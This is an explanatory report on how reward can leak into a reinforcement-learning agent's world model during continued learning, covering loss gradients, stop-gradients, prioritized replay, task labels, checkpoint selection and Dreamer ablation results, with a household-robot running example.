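# Keeping a world model reward-agnostic once an agent keeps learning under reward

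## World models, reward, and what a reward-free stage is

A world model is the learned part of an artificial agent that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. The term is used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. With a world model, the agent can compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. Some researchers train the world model first, on prediction alone, and add a reward only afterwards, so that the predictions don't depend on the reward. This independence can break down when the agent is put to use and keeps learning. Reward then influences what the agent does, and therefore what it sees, and the learning signal from reward may also change the networks that make the predictions.

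### The parts of a model-based agent

A household robot has one job, which is to move dirty mugs from the kitchen counter to the dishwasher. At each time step $t$, its camera produces an image $o_t$, which contains too many numbers to predict easily. A network called the *encoder* therefore compresses the image into a *latent state* $z_t$, an internal description of the situation. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early system that compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Many encoders also take in a summary of earlier steps, because a single image can't show a mug that is now hidden behind the kettle.

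The *dynamics predictor* takes the latent state and an action $a_t$, such as "close the gripper", and predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1}$. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a multi-step forecast, called a rollout, though small errors compound.

Two small networks then read the latent state. The *reward head* estimates the immediate reward, here one point for each mug that lands in the rack. The *value head* estimates the total still to come, with each later step counting a little less:

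$$V(z_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use 0.997 for their agent DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. At that value, a mug racked 230 steps from now is worth about half as much as a mug racked now.

The *policy* is the network that picks actions. A *replay buffer* stores the robot's past images, actions and rewards and supplies the training batches. Some agents use the world model to search for a good plan when they act. Others rely on *imagination training*, which starts from a remembered situation. The policy picks an action, the dynamics predictor predicts the result, and the reward head scores it. After about a dozen of these steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. The robot can practise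 this way without breaking real mugs, but the policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes by choosing grasps that score well in imagination but would fail on the counter.

Zidan and colleagues, like much of the field, count the reward predictor as part of the world model. In this report, "world model" means only the encoder and the dynamics predictor, because the question is how reward affects those two.

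### The loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the networks are. In generic form the loss for a world model with a reward head is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}(\phi,\theta,\omega)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the encoder, $\theta$ for those of the dynamics predictor and $\omega$ for those of the heads. The prediction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures how far the forecasts miss. It may compare a predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image, or a reconstructed image with the real one. The reward term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}$ measures the error of the reward head, and in many agents that of the value head as well. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

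Each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient gives that direction. For the encoder it has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \phi} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}}{\partial \phi}$$

Reward affects the encoder through the last term. Suppose the robot earns points only for dirty mugs and the reward head keeps confusing dirty mugs with clean ones. The reward term will change the encoder until the latent states separate the two, even though a coffee stain doesn't affect how a mug moves.

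The terms in this formula vary widely between agents. DreamerV3 adds reward prediction to image reconstruction. According to Murphy's textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot-control method TD-MPC2 sums the errors in latent state, reward and value, while DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no observation term and trains its model only on reward, value and the choice of move. MuZero still plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

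There is a good reason to train a world model partly on reward, which Murphy discusses as *objective mismatch*. A network of limited size that trains only to predict images will use its capacity on whatever covers the most pixels. In the kitchen, that means the tiles and wallpaper, while the small mug moving on the counter contributes almost nothing to the error. Adding a reward term shifts capacity back to the mug. A world model shaped by reward may therefore be better for a robot that will do one job for its whole working life.

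### Prediction first, reward afterwards

The first reason to keep reward out of a world model is that some robots will have more than one job. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that the usual latent models are tied to the task they trained on and generalise poorly to new ones. The remedy considered here is a *reward-free stage*, a period in which the world model learns before anyone attaches a reward, so $\lambda$ is zero in the formula.

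Such a stage uses *self-supervised learning*, which trains on prediction targets taken from the data itself, with no reward or human label. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes it as two operations. A task generator turns each raw sample $x$ into an input $x_{\text{in}}$ and a target $x_{\text{tar}}$, and training then looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss between $f(x_{\text{in}})$ and $x_{\text{tar}}$. For the robot, the input is the current image plus the motor command, and the target is the next image or its latent state. The robot gets a new target every second simply by operating. If the target is a latent state, the encoder can reach zero error by mapping every image to the same vector. To prevent this well-known problem, called collapse, designers add a safeguard such as image reconstruction or a penalty on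 latent states that carry too little information.

*InDRiVE* (2025), a project on simulated driving, follows the two-stage recipe strictly. In the first stage, an exploring policy gathers trajectories and the world model trains on them, without computing, storing or using a task reward. In the second stage, the researchers introduce the task reward and train only the reward head, the value estimate and the task policy, keeping the dynamics frozen by default. "Reward-free" means free of *task* reward; the exploring policy still pursues a bonus, for example for reaching situations where an ensemble of predictors disagrees.

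Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a latent world model on trajectories with no reward labels and used it to plan routes to a goal. They then made the same agent flee a pursuer by flipping the sign of the planning cost, without any retraining. It escaped more reliably than the only competing method that could attempt the task. With plentiful, good data, however, it reached its goals in about 80% of trials, while the best competing method reached them in all of them. All of these tests involved simple navigation.

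Evidence also comes from physical robots. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained a video world model on unstructured play, froze it, and then trained policies on new manipulation tasks inside it, with a separate vision-language model judging success. Starting from three demonstrations per task, the policies improved their success rate by 21.7 percentage points.

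*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 24 exploration bonuses. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the agents matched one that had trained on the task reward throughout. In Craftax, an open-ended game of gathering and crafting, the best agent reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's performance. A reward-free stage can therefore come much closer to replacing reward in a small world than in a large one.

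The second attraction of keeping reward out of a world model's training is that it should prevent a bias towards high-reward outcomes. A planner needs to find out when a plan will fail, and a model with this bias will rate a clumsy grasp as highly as a sound one. Whether excluding reward prevents the bias depends on what counts as excluding it.

### Three senses of "reward-agnostic"

A world model is *reward-agnostic* if reward has not shaped it, and that can mean three things:

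- *In the gradients:* no learning signal derived from reward reaches $\phi$ or $\theta$. Either $\lambda$ is zero, or a *stop-gradient* sits between the latent state and the heads, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but lets no learning signal flow back.
- *In the training data:* no reward-seeking policy chose the experience that the model trained on.
- *In the predictions:* for a given state $s$ and action $a$, the forecast does not depend on the reward function, so that $p_R(s' \mid s,a) = p_{R'}(s' \mid s,a)$ for any two reward functions $R$ and $R'$.

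Physics does not depend on reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bowl that slides the same way whether the instruction is to shelve it or to push it aside.

*Reward contamination* is any difference in a world model that exists because of the agent's reward function. For example, if we rewarded one of two identical robots for tasks involving mugs and the other for watering plants, any differences the rewards caused between their world models after a year would be contamination. This includes differences in latent states that never affect a forecast.

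With a stop-gradient under its reward head, the robot can easily pass the test on gradients and fail the one on data. If it is rewarded for collecting mugs, it will see the counter ten thousand times and never see the cupboard under the sink. Keller and colleagues' pretraining works the same way, but rewards curiosity instead of mug collection. They block the gradients from every exploration bonus, so each bonus shapes the world model only through the experience the agent collects.

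In the reverse arrangement, the robot wanders at random for a month, and we label the recordings with mug points afterwards and train on both terms of the loss. Reward played no part in collecting the data, but it still shapes the encoder, which may stop representing houseplants to make room for coffee stains.

Either robot could still pass the test on predictions. A policy determines how often each situation and action appear in the data, but not what follows from them. If the latent state keeps everything relevant, the network is large enough, and the data includes some experience of every action in every situation, the predictions converge on the truth regardless of which policy collected the data. Real robots don't fully meet any of these conditions, so errors accumulate where the policy rarely goes.

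Training data made up mostly of successes can bias a world model's forecasts towards success. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, includes a case in which the robot fails to lift a milk carton but the model's video shows a clean lift. The accompanying analysis attributes this to mostly successful training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *World Models Dream of Success*, because they varied the data while keeping the architecture and training objective fixed. On a physical arm, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations gave success-like predictions for 90% of failing action sequences. Mixing in altered action sequences with their actual outcomes, both failures and successes, reduced this to 33%. This kind of optimism can arise without a reward gradient, because if the data show only one action per situation, a model can fit them perfectly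 without learning what any other action would have done.

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has a world model that is reward-agnostic in one sense but not in another. Its attention mask stops the current task from entering the forecasts directly, so switching the task from wood to diamonds cannot alter a forecast. But the second training phase applies a reward loss to the same network that makes the forecasts, so finetuning on different rewards might have changed them.

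### The problem at deployment

A world model frozen after the reward-free stage can become inaccurate as the world changes, for example when the gripper wears or the household buys heavier mugs. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger training set cannot solve the problem, because real life always contains unseen cases and keeps changing. Freezing the model can make planning much worse. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, altered the dynamics of four simulated environments, planning with a frozen world model scored 0.267 on average, compared with a best score of 0.678 for one that kept updating.

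Updating a world model carries risks, two of which arise even without reward. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier knowledge caused by training on new data. It happens because the model uses the same parameters for old and new situations, and a batch from the new kitchen contains nothing to preserve the model's predictions about the old one. A robot that has spent a month with an induction hob may predict poorly when it encounters a gas flame again. Forgetting can be measured as the increase in prediction error on old data after the update.

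*Plasticity loss* is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. A network has lost plasticity if it ends with a larger error than a freshly initialised network after both train on the same new data for the same number of updates. This differs from forgetting, since a robot might predict the old kitchen as well as ever and still be unable to learn the new one.

Reward adds to these, because the robot updates its model while trying to earn points. Published designs differ in where reward affects the model. Keller and colleagues keep task reward out during pretraining, then let reward gradients flow through the world model when the agent adapts to a task. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which a reward predictor helps shape the latent states in simulation and only the transition dynamics update after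 deployment. Zhang and colleagues never send reward gradients into the world model, but their planner chooses actions to maximise predicted reward, so reward still influences the experience the model continues to learn from.

The question is most pressing for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general intelligence whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has analysed this kind of system at length. It would learn continually while acting, as children do from birth, with no separate pretraining phase in which to build a world model before it received reward.

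## How reward can reach a world model after pretraining

In deployment, a learning agent repeatedly acts and stores the experience, updates its world model, and then updates its policy. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe this loop as the basic algorithm of the field in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward is supposed to drive the policy update, but it can also affect the world-model update, through gradients or by other routes.

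Write $\psi$ for all the parameters of the world model, $\phi$ and $\theta$ together. One update is then a weighted average of gradients:

$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k - \eta \sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\psi\Big[\ell_{\text{pred}}(x_i, c;\psi) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{rew}}(x_i;\psi,\omega)\Big], \qquad x_i \sim d^{\pi_k}$$

Each $x_i$ is a stored transition: what the robot saw, did, earned and saw next. The distribution $d^{\pi_k}$ is the experience that the current policy collects, usually mixed with older experience from the replay buffer. The weights $w_i$ add up to one, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ is any description of the task that the predictor receives. Reward can enter in five places:

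- Gradients from the heads. If $\lambda$ is above zero, the errors of a reward, value or policy head change $\psi$ directly.
- The choice of data. A policy that seeks mug points fills $d^{\pi_k}$ with pictures of the counter.
- The weights. A replay scheme may draw a transition more often because it earned a lot, or a loss may count some prediction errors more than others because they matter for reward.
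- Task information. If $c$ names the job, the forecast can depend on the job.
- Selection. Engineers often save many copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, or try several settings, and keep whichever earned the most.

A stop-gradient under the heads shuts out only the gradients.

### Two features and one number

To work through the gradient route by hand, suppose the encoder must compress the kitchen into a single number $z$. Only the light and the stain on the mug vary. They are independent, with variances 4 and 1 respectively, and the reward equals the size of the stain. The encoder mixes light and stain in some proportion, and a decoder and a reward head make the best linear estimates they can from $z$.

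Let $p$ be the share of the variance of $z$ that comes from the light. The squared error is then $4(1-p)$ for the light, $p$ for the stain, and $p$ again for the reward. With a reward loss of weight $\lambda$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = 4(1-p) + p + \lambda p = 4 + (\lambda - 3)\,p$$

This loss is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$. With reconstruction alone ($\lambda = 0$), the minimum is at $p=1$, where the latent keeps the light and drops the stain. Once $\lambda$ passes 3, the minimum moves to $p=0$, where the latent keeps the stain and drops the light.

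| What $z$ keeps | Reconstruction error | Reward error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| Stain | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The best latent changes abruptly, from containing only light at a weight of 2.9 to containing only stain at 3.1. In effect, the reward loss makes the stain count as though its variance were $1+\lambda$. After the switch, the model's best forecast of the light is the light's long-run average, which will be a problem if the robot's next job is to work the blinds.

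Pretraining makes the model a little slower to leave the old solution. A latent that contains only light carries no information about reward, so the best reward head ignores it and sends back no gradient. But above a weight of 3 this balance is unstable. Ordinary training noise will introduce a trace of the stain into $z$, and any such trace produces a gradient that enlarges it.

If the encoder can store two numbers instead of one, it can keep both features and reduce both errors to zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Reward may still influence how the latent scales or rotates the two features, but it no longer pushes the encoder to discard either.

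In real agents, a reward loss with a weight of 1 can still contribute very little to the world model's total loss. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured the losses of DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3, and found the reward loss two orders of magnitude smaller than the observation loss. The observation loss sums over every pixel and colour channel, while the reward is one number. Raising the reward weight to 10 or 100 could make the agent learn considerably faster on three simulated robot-arm tasks.

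At the default weight, the model had learned that the lever moves when the arm moves. On a fixed set of recordings of an arm pulling a lever, it predicted a lifted lever even when the arm had missed. A weight of 100 corrected this, so reward gradients can make a forecast more accurate, at least about the objects that the reward depends on. Reward did not work well by itself, though. When the observation loss was removed entirely, the agent did worse and its results varied a lot between runs.

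In *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024), the latent state gets no gradient from image reconstruction. It learns by predicting rewards, values, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent just took. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the background of a control task with unrelated videos, MuDreamer learned to ignore the videos, leaving a large part of the visible scene out of its model, while DreamerV3 encoded them in its latent state.

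The kind of head matters as well. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents with the same network design to solve the same simulated maze. One learned values and the other learned a policy directly. Both solved the maze, but the value learner gave similar internal states to positions that the maze's symmetry makes equivalent, while the policy learner gave similar states to positions that call for the same move. A third agent, which gathered data the way the policy learner did but learned values, resembled the value learner. This suggests that the objective caused the difference, not the data. None of these agents had a world model, so the result applies only to encoders.

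### How much a reward head can add

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested something close to the kitchen example on a full DreamerV3-style model. The images contained four slowly varying coordinates, which were all the task required, and a distractor pattern with much higher variance. Vakalis trained a probe, a small model that reads a given quantity out of a network's internal state, to recover the four coordinates from the latent state, and scored it by R-squared, the share of variance recovered. A linear readout directly from the images reached about 0.85.

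When the value head was trained to predict a single number, a fixed combination of the four coordinates, the probe recovered the full set of coordinates with an R-squared of only 0.10 and the combination itself with 0.49. When the head was trained to predict all four coordinates, the R-squared for the full set rose to 0.765. The model, latent size and training budget were the same in both cases.

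Those two targets also differed in their encoding and in the form of the head, so Vakalis followed up with a cleaner test that varied only the number of independent things the head had to predict. Vakalis names this number the *supervision rank*. If $L$ is the vector of coordinates, $\Sigma_L$ its covariance, and the target is $Y = U^\top L$, then

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top \Sigma_L\, U\big)$$

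A head that predicts only the sum of the four coordinates has rank one, even if it outputs that sum three times. For each rank from one to four, the latent state gained that many coordinates. The same pattern appeared, slightly more weakly, when the training signal came through the model's value head. Giving a rank-one target more weight did not add a second coordinate, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect.

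This is mildly reassuring about reward contamination, because a single simple reward affects only a small part of the latent state, and raising $\lambda$ does not enlarge that part. Contamination could affect more of the latent state in a robot that gains a new reward head with each new job, because each head may add another independent target.

A reward head also adds nothing when prediction already captures the same information, as with the two-number latent in the kitchen example. Trained networks gave the same result in another of Vakalis's environments, where each frame plainly showed all four coordinates. Reconstruction alone captured all four, and models with a scalar value head or a full family of value targets captured the same four.

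Vakalis's title refers to three questions that are easy to confuse. *Reachability* is whether any training signal could identify a quantity. *Admission* is whether a probe can recover that quantity from the trained latent state. *Assignment* is which signal's route carries it when more than one could.

A world model can fail to learn a quantity even when it could be recovered from the model's observations. Vakalis tested five models in an environment with a hidden coefficient that could be recovered by comparing successive frames, but not from any single frame. Tracking the coefficient would have improved the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and none of the models did so. Adding a head that predicted the coefficient brought recovery to 0.78 in one training run. In a second run, the model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the head ten times the weight. A reward that depends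 on such a quantity could therefore add something to a world model that prediction had left out, perhaps the weight of a mug that a robot can feel only through the drag on its arm.

Vakalis made one quantity available both in single frames and through its effect over time, and predicted that the latent state would rely on whichever source, if removed, would raise the training loss more. The latent state relied on the frames in every case, even when removing the temporal source would have raised the loss more. Both sources were forms of prediction, so the experiment did not compare reward with prediction. The result is still a reason not to judge reward's influence by the size of its loss term.

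Vakalis tested compact models in controlled environments and makes no claim about natural images. The count of coordinates depends on a linear probe and a threshold, so it would miss information that isn't linearly encoded. The targets were also linear. A nonlinear reward can depend on several directions at once even though it is one number, so "one reward, one direction" may well fail for real rewards. Most importantly, Vakalis notes that what a model learns without a task head may change once that head joins the training, but leaves this hypothesis untested. A pretrained world model that starts to receive reward is in exactly this situation.

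### Weights that change the forecast

Sample weights look harmless, since they only alter how often the model studies each example. Whether they are harmless depends on what the weight depends on. With enough capacity and data, a model that trains on weighted examples converges to

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; w(s,a,s')\; p(s' \mid s,a)$$

The forecast is still correct if the weight depends only on the situation and the action, because the weight then cancels out. If the weight depends on the outcome $s'$, the forecast is wrong, and a larger network won't fix it.

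Prioritised replay uses weights that depend on outcomes. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) ranks stored transitions by their temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how far the result differed from the value estimate. In the usual formula, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the probability of drawing transition $i$ is

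$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

Suppose a grasp works 90% of the time, a success earns one point and ends the episode, and the value estimate is a correct 0.9. The size of the error is 0.1 after a success and 0.9 after a failure. With $\alpha = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, successes get a total weight of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and failures get $0.1 \times 0.9$. These weights are equal, so a world model that trains on the draws will forecast a 50% chance of success. It will forecast 50% whatever the true success rate $p$ is, because both weights equal $p(1-p)$.

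The standard remedy multiplies each gradient by $(1/(N P(i)))^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. This fully removes the distortion only when $\beta = 1$, and $\beta$ usually starts low and reaches 1 at the end of training. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how uneven sampling biases value estimates, and a world model that shares the buffer has the same problem.

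In *DreamerV3-XP*, Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025) apply such a scheme to a world model. Their priority score for a trajectory combines its total return, its return multiplied by the error of the value estimate, and its reconstruction error. They report a lower dynamics loss on all five tasks tested, with at most two runs per task. But they measured this loss during training, on batches the scheme had selected, so it doesn't show that the model's forecasts improved on ordinary experience. Drawing high-return trajectories more often also skews the training data towards successes, and the same imbalance made Xu and colleagues' robot-arm model predict success for failing actions.

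Some designers want the bias. Wei and colleagues describe a family of methods that fit the model and the policy to one shared objective, and in one of them the ideal model is

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

If a grasp works half the time and success is worth one unit more than failure, this model forecasts success with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. Plots of a related method's forecasts showed the expected tilt towards high-value states, and that method often beat its competitors by a wide margin on robot tasks with sparse rewards. Its policy objective includes a correction for the gap between model and world, so anyone who reused the model without that correction would be relying on forecasts that are too optimistic.

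Other weighting schemes use reward only indirectly or not at all. *Live in the Moment* (2022) gives more weight to data from policies that resemble the current one, so reward affects the weights only through the policy it has trained. Wei and colleagues contrast this with ordinary likelihood training, which they call "policy-agnostic". *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) favours experiences that the model has rarely trained on or predicts badly. These priorities do not depend on reward, though they can still distort the odds of rare outcomes. The approach does not seem to hurt performance. Published scores on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, are 19.4% for prioritised replay of this kind and 14.5% for plain DreamerV3.

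### Task labels and checkpoints

A world model that receives the task label can use it as a shortcut. In recordings labelled "load the mugs", the mugs usually end up in the rack, so the model can predict a racked mug from the label alone, whatever the gripper does. Hafner and colleagues call this causal confusion, and Dreamer 4's attention mask is meant to prevent it. *CausalDreamer* (2026) uses the same kind of mask. The robot's actions still carry some information about the task, but this is fine because predictions should depend on the actions.

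Selecting checkpoints by reward is harder to avoid, because the alternatives don't work well. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game about landing a craft gently on a pad. They saved 100 checkpoints and had a planner fly the lander with each one. In their main run, the smoothed return peaked at +153 and later collapsed, while the prediction error on held-out recordings kept falling. In a separate panel of eight runs, five collapsed. One random seed collapsed on one model of graphics card but not on another.

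Smolyanskiy and Shock then searched for a warning sign that would not require flying. They screened 108 statistics computed from the models and the recordings, and none passed their significance test. The best candidate failed on new runs. Their practical advice is to spend a small budget on test flights. An engineer who follows it and keeps the checkpoint with the highest return has let reward choose the world model, even if no reward gradient ever touched it. (Their own model did train on a reward loss, so it isn't a test of selection in isolation.)

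Picking one checkpoint out of 100 by return passes little information about reward into the parameters, at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The total grows if a manufacturer repeats the choice every week for years, and grows more if it also uses return to tune the learning rate, the latent size and $\lambda$.

### Scarce and ample capacity

The best evidence on when reward's influence matters comes from Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their loss multiplies each squared prediction error by the squared slope of the value function in that dimension:

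$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\Big|_{s'_i}\right)^{2} \big(\hat s'_{ij} - s'_{ij}\big)^2$$

In the kitchen example, this would multiply every error about the light by zero. A stop-gradient under the heads would not block it, because it doesn't need a reward gradient through a head.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the value-weighted model performed no differently from a model given ordinary prediction training when both used the usual network of four layers of 200 units. With fewer layers of 64 units each, the ordinary model lost performance quickly, and at the smallest size the robot could not stay upright for even a short time. The value-weighted model kept nearly all of its performance. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the observations had a similar effect. Five hurt neither model, fifteen hurt the ordinary model much more, and with twenty neither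 could balance the robot consistently.

When capacity is scarce, reward gradients and value-weighted losses are the most worrying routes, because they determine what the model leaves out. When capacity is ample, they have little effect, as in Voelcker and colleagues' large network and Vakalis's fully visible coordinates. A bigger network doesn't remove the other influences. Outcome-dependent weights and task labels change which forecast scores best in training, and the policy's choice of data leaves some situations with no examples. Selection by return also operates at any network size, though weakly.

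"Ample" has to mean that prediction has captured the relevant information, which spare room in the latent state doesn't guarantee. Vakalis's models had the capacity to represent the hidden coefficient but didn't, because it improved prediction so little. Most agents of interest are probably on the scarce side by this standard. Ma and colleagues' robot-arm scenes were visually simple, and extra reward weight still helped. In *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), cutting the reward head's gradients lowered the agent's Crafter score from 16.2% to 12.7%. A real kitchen contains far more to predict than either environment, so reward gradients would affect much of what a household robot's world model represents.

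## Blocking reward gradients with stop-gradients

The most direct defence against reward gradients is a stop-gradient between the latent state and the heads that take it as input, which takes one line of code to add. Researchers have compared game-playing agents with and without such blocks since 2020, and robots since 2025. Blocking the gradients has usually reduced performance only slightly when the rest of the network had its own strong training signal.

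### How the operator works

In symbols, the stop-gradient operator $\operatorname{sg}$ has two properties:

$$\operatorname{sg}(z) = z, \qquad \frac{\partial \operatorname{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

No ordinary function has both. The operator is really an instruction to the software to treat this number as a constant.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the kitchen robot's encoder multiplies one measurement, the darkness of a stain, by a weight $\phi$. The darkness is $o = 2$ and the weight is 1, so the latent state is $z = 2$. The reward head multiplies $z$ by $\omega = 0.5$ and predicts a reward of 1. The robot then drops the mug and earns nothing. For the squared error $(\hat r - r)^2$, the gradients are

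$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}}{\partial \omega} = 2(\hat r - r)\,z = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}}{\partial \phi} = 2(\hat r - r)\,\omega\, o = 2$$

With a step size of 0.05, the head's weight falls to 0.3 and the encoder's to 0.9. The same stain now produces a latent state of 1.8, so every forecast that starts from that state shifts too. If the head takes $\operatorname{sg}(z)$ as input instead, the gradient is still 4 for the head's weight but 0 for the encoder's, so the dropped mug changes only the head.

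In code, an agent uses one of the two reward lines below:

```
z         = encoder(image)
z_next    = dynamics(z, action)
loss_pred = error(decoder(z_next), next_image)

# open: reward trains the head and the encoder
loss_rew  = error(reward_head(z), reward)

# blocked: reward trains only the head
loss_rew  = error(reward_head(stop_gradient(z)), reward)

update(all_networks, gradient_of(loss_pred + lam * loss_rew))
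```

The stop-gradient has to cover every input to the reward, value and policy heads. In the Dreamer agents, the latent state has two parts, a recurrent memory $h_t$ and a description $z_t$ of the current image, and the reward head takes both as input. Applying the stop-gradient only to $z_t$ still lets reward gradients train the memory, which is part of the dynamics.

On continuous-control tasks, DreamerV2 trains its policy by sending value gradients backwards through the imagined steps. A stop-gradient between those steps would cut off the policy's learning signal, so DreamerV2 instead lets the gradient pass through the dynamics predictor and uses it to update only the policy's parameters.

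An agent's code can contain stop-gradients and still pass reward gradients into the world model. DreamerV3 uses stop-gradients to control how quickly the encoder and the dynamics predictor move towards each other, but its reward loss still trains the encoder.

A head that sends no gradients into the world model can learn even during the reward-free stage. Keller and colleagues train a reward predictor and a task policy this way alongside their exploring agent, so they can test the agent on the task before it has collected any experience in pursuit of the task reward.

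### The Atari ablations

The first large ablation of reward gradients, an experiment that disables them to measure what they contribute, came with DreamerV2. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained a separate agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million steps. One variant stopped the reward gradients before they reached the latent state, and another stopped the image-reconstruction gradients.

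Stopping the reward gradients improved the score on 15 games, lowered it on 22 and left it within 5% on the other 18. Stopping the image gradients improved the score on 3 games and lowered it on 51, with one tie.

| Agent | Median, relative to a professional player | Mean, relative to a professional player | Mean share of the world record, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamerV2 | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
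| Reward gradients stopped | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

A few games with enormous scores dominate the mean in the middle column, so its large fall is weak evidence of harm. Hafner and colleagues recommend the last column for this reason, and blocking reward gradients makes almost no difference there. The split of 15 to 22 is also weak evidence of harm. If blocking had no effect and each of those 37 games were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

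Hafner and colleagues suggest that latent states which don't specialise in past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The improvement on 15 games is weak evidence for this, because each agent was tested on the game it had trained on, with the same reward. The variant also blocked only the reward gradients, so the head that predicts when an episode ends presumably kept shaping the latent state. In a game that ends when the player dies, this head supplies some of the same information as reward.

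Hafner and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3 in 2023, on 14 tasks from a wider range of environments. This time they stopped both the reward and value gradients in one variant and the reconstruction gradients in the other. They published learning curves instead of a table of scores, and concluded that the agent's performance depends mostly on reconstruction. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, keeps this conclusion and adds that future variants could pretrain on unsupervised data. Reconstruction matters more than reward in these agents, but reward gradients may still contribute something.

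The result also depends on having reconstruction to train the model when reward gradients are blocked. Dreamer-CDP doesn't reconstruct images, and its Crafter score fell without reward gradients. MuZero would do far worse, because blocking the gradients from its heads would leave nothing to train its encoder.

### Dreamer 4, phase by phase

Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. Hafner and colleagues trained it in three phases, and the path from reward to the world model differs in each.

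The first phase uses no rewards. An encoder learns to compress video into latent states by filling in hidden patches of each frame, and the researchers then freeze it. The dynamics predictor, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, learns to predict the video's latent states from earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Transformers process information in units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention passes information between them.

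The second phase turns the world model into an agent. The researchers insert an extra *agent token* at each time step, which carries one of 20 tasks. From its output $h_t$, a policy head predicts the human player's actions and a reward head predicts the rewards, for the current step and the next eight. The video loss continues, to preserve what the model has learned:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}(\theta) - \sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p_\theta(a_{t+n} \mid h_t) - \sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

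An attention mask determines which tokens can read which. Agent tokens read from the image and action tokens, but no other token can read from an agent token. If $q$ is the task and $\hat z$ the forecast, then for fixed parameters

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial q} = 0, \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}}}{\partial \theta} \neq 0$$

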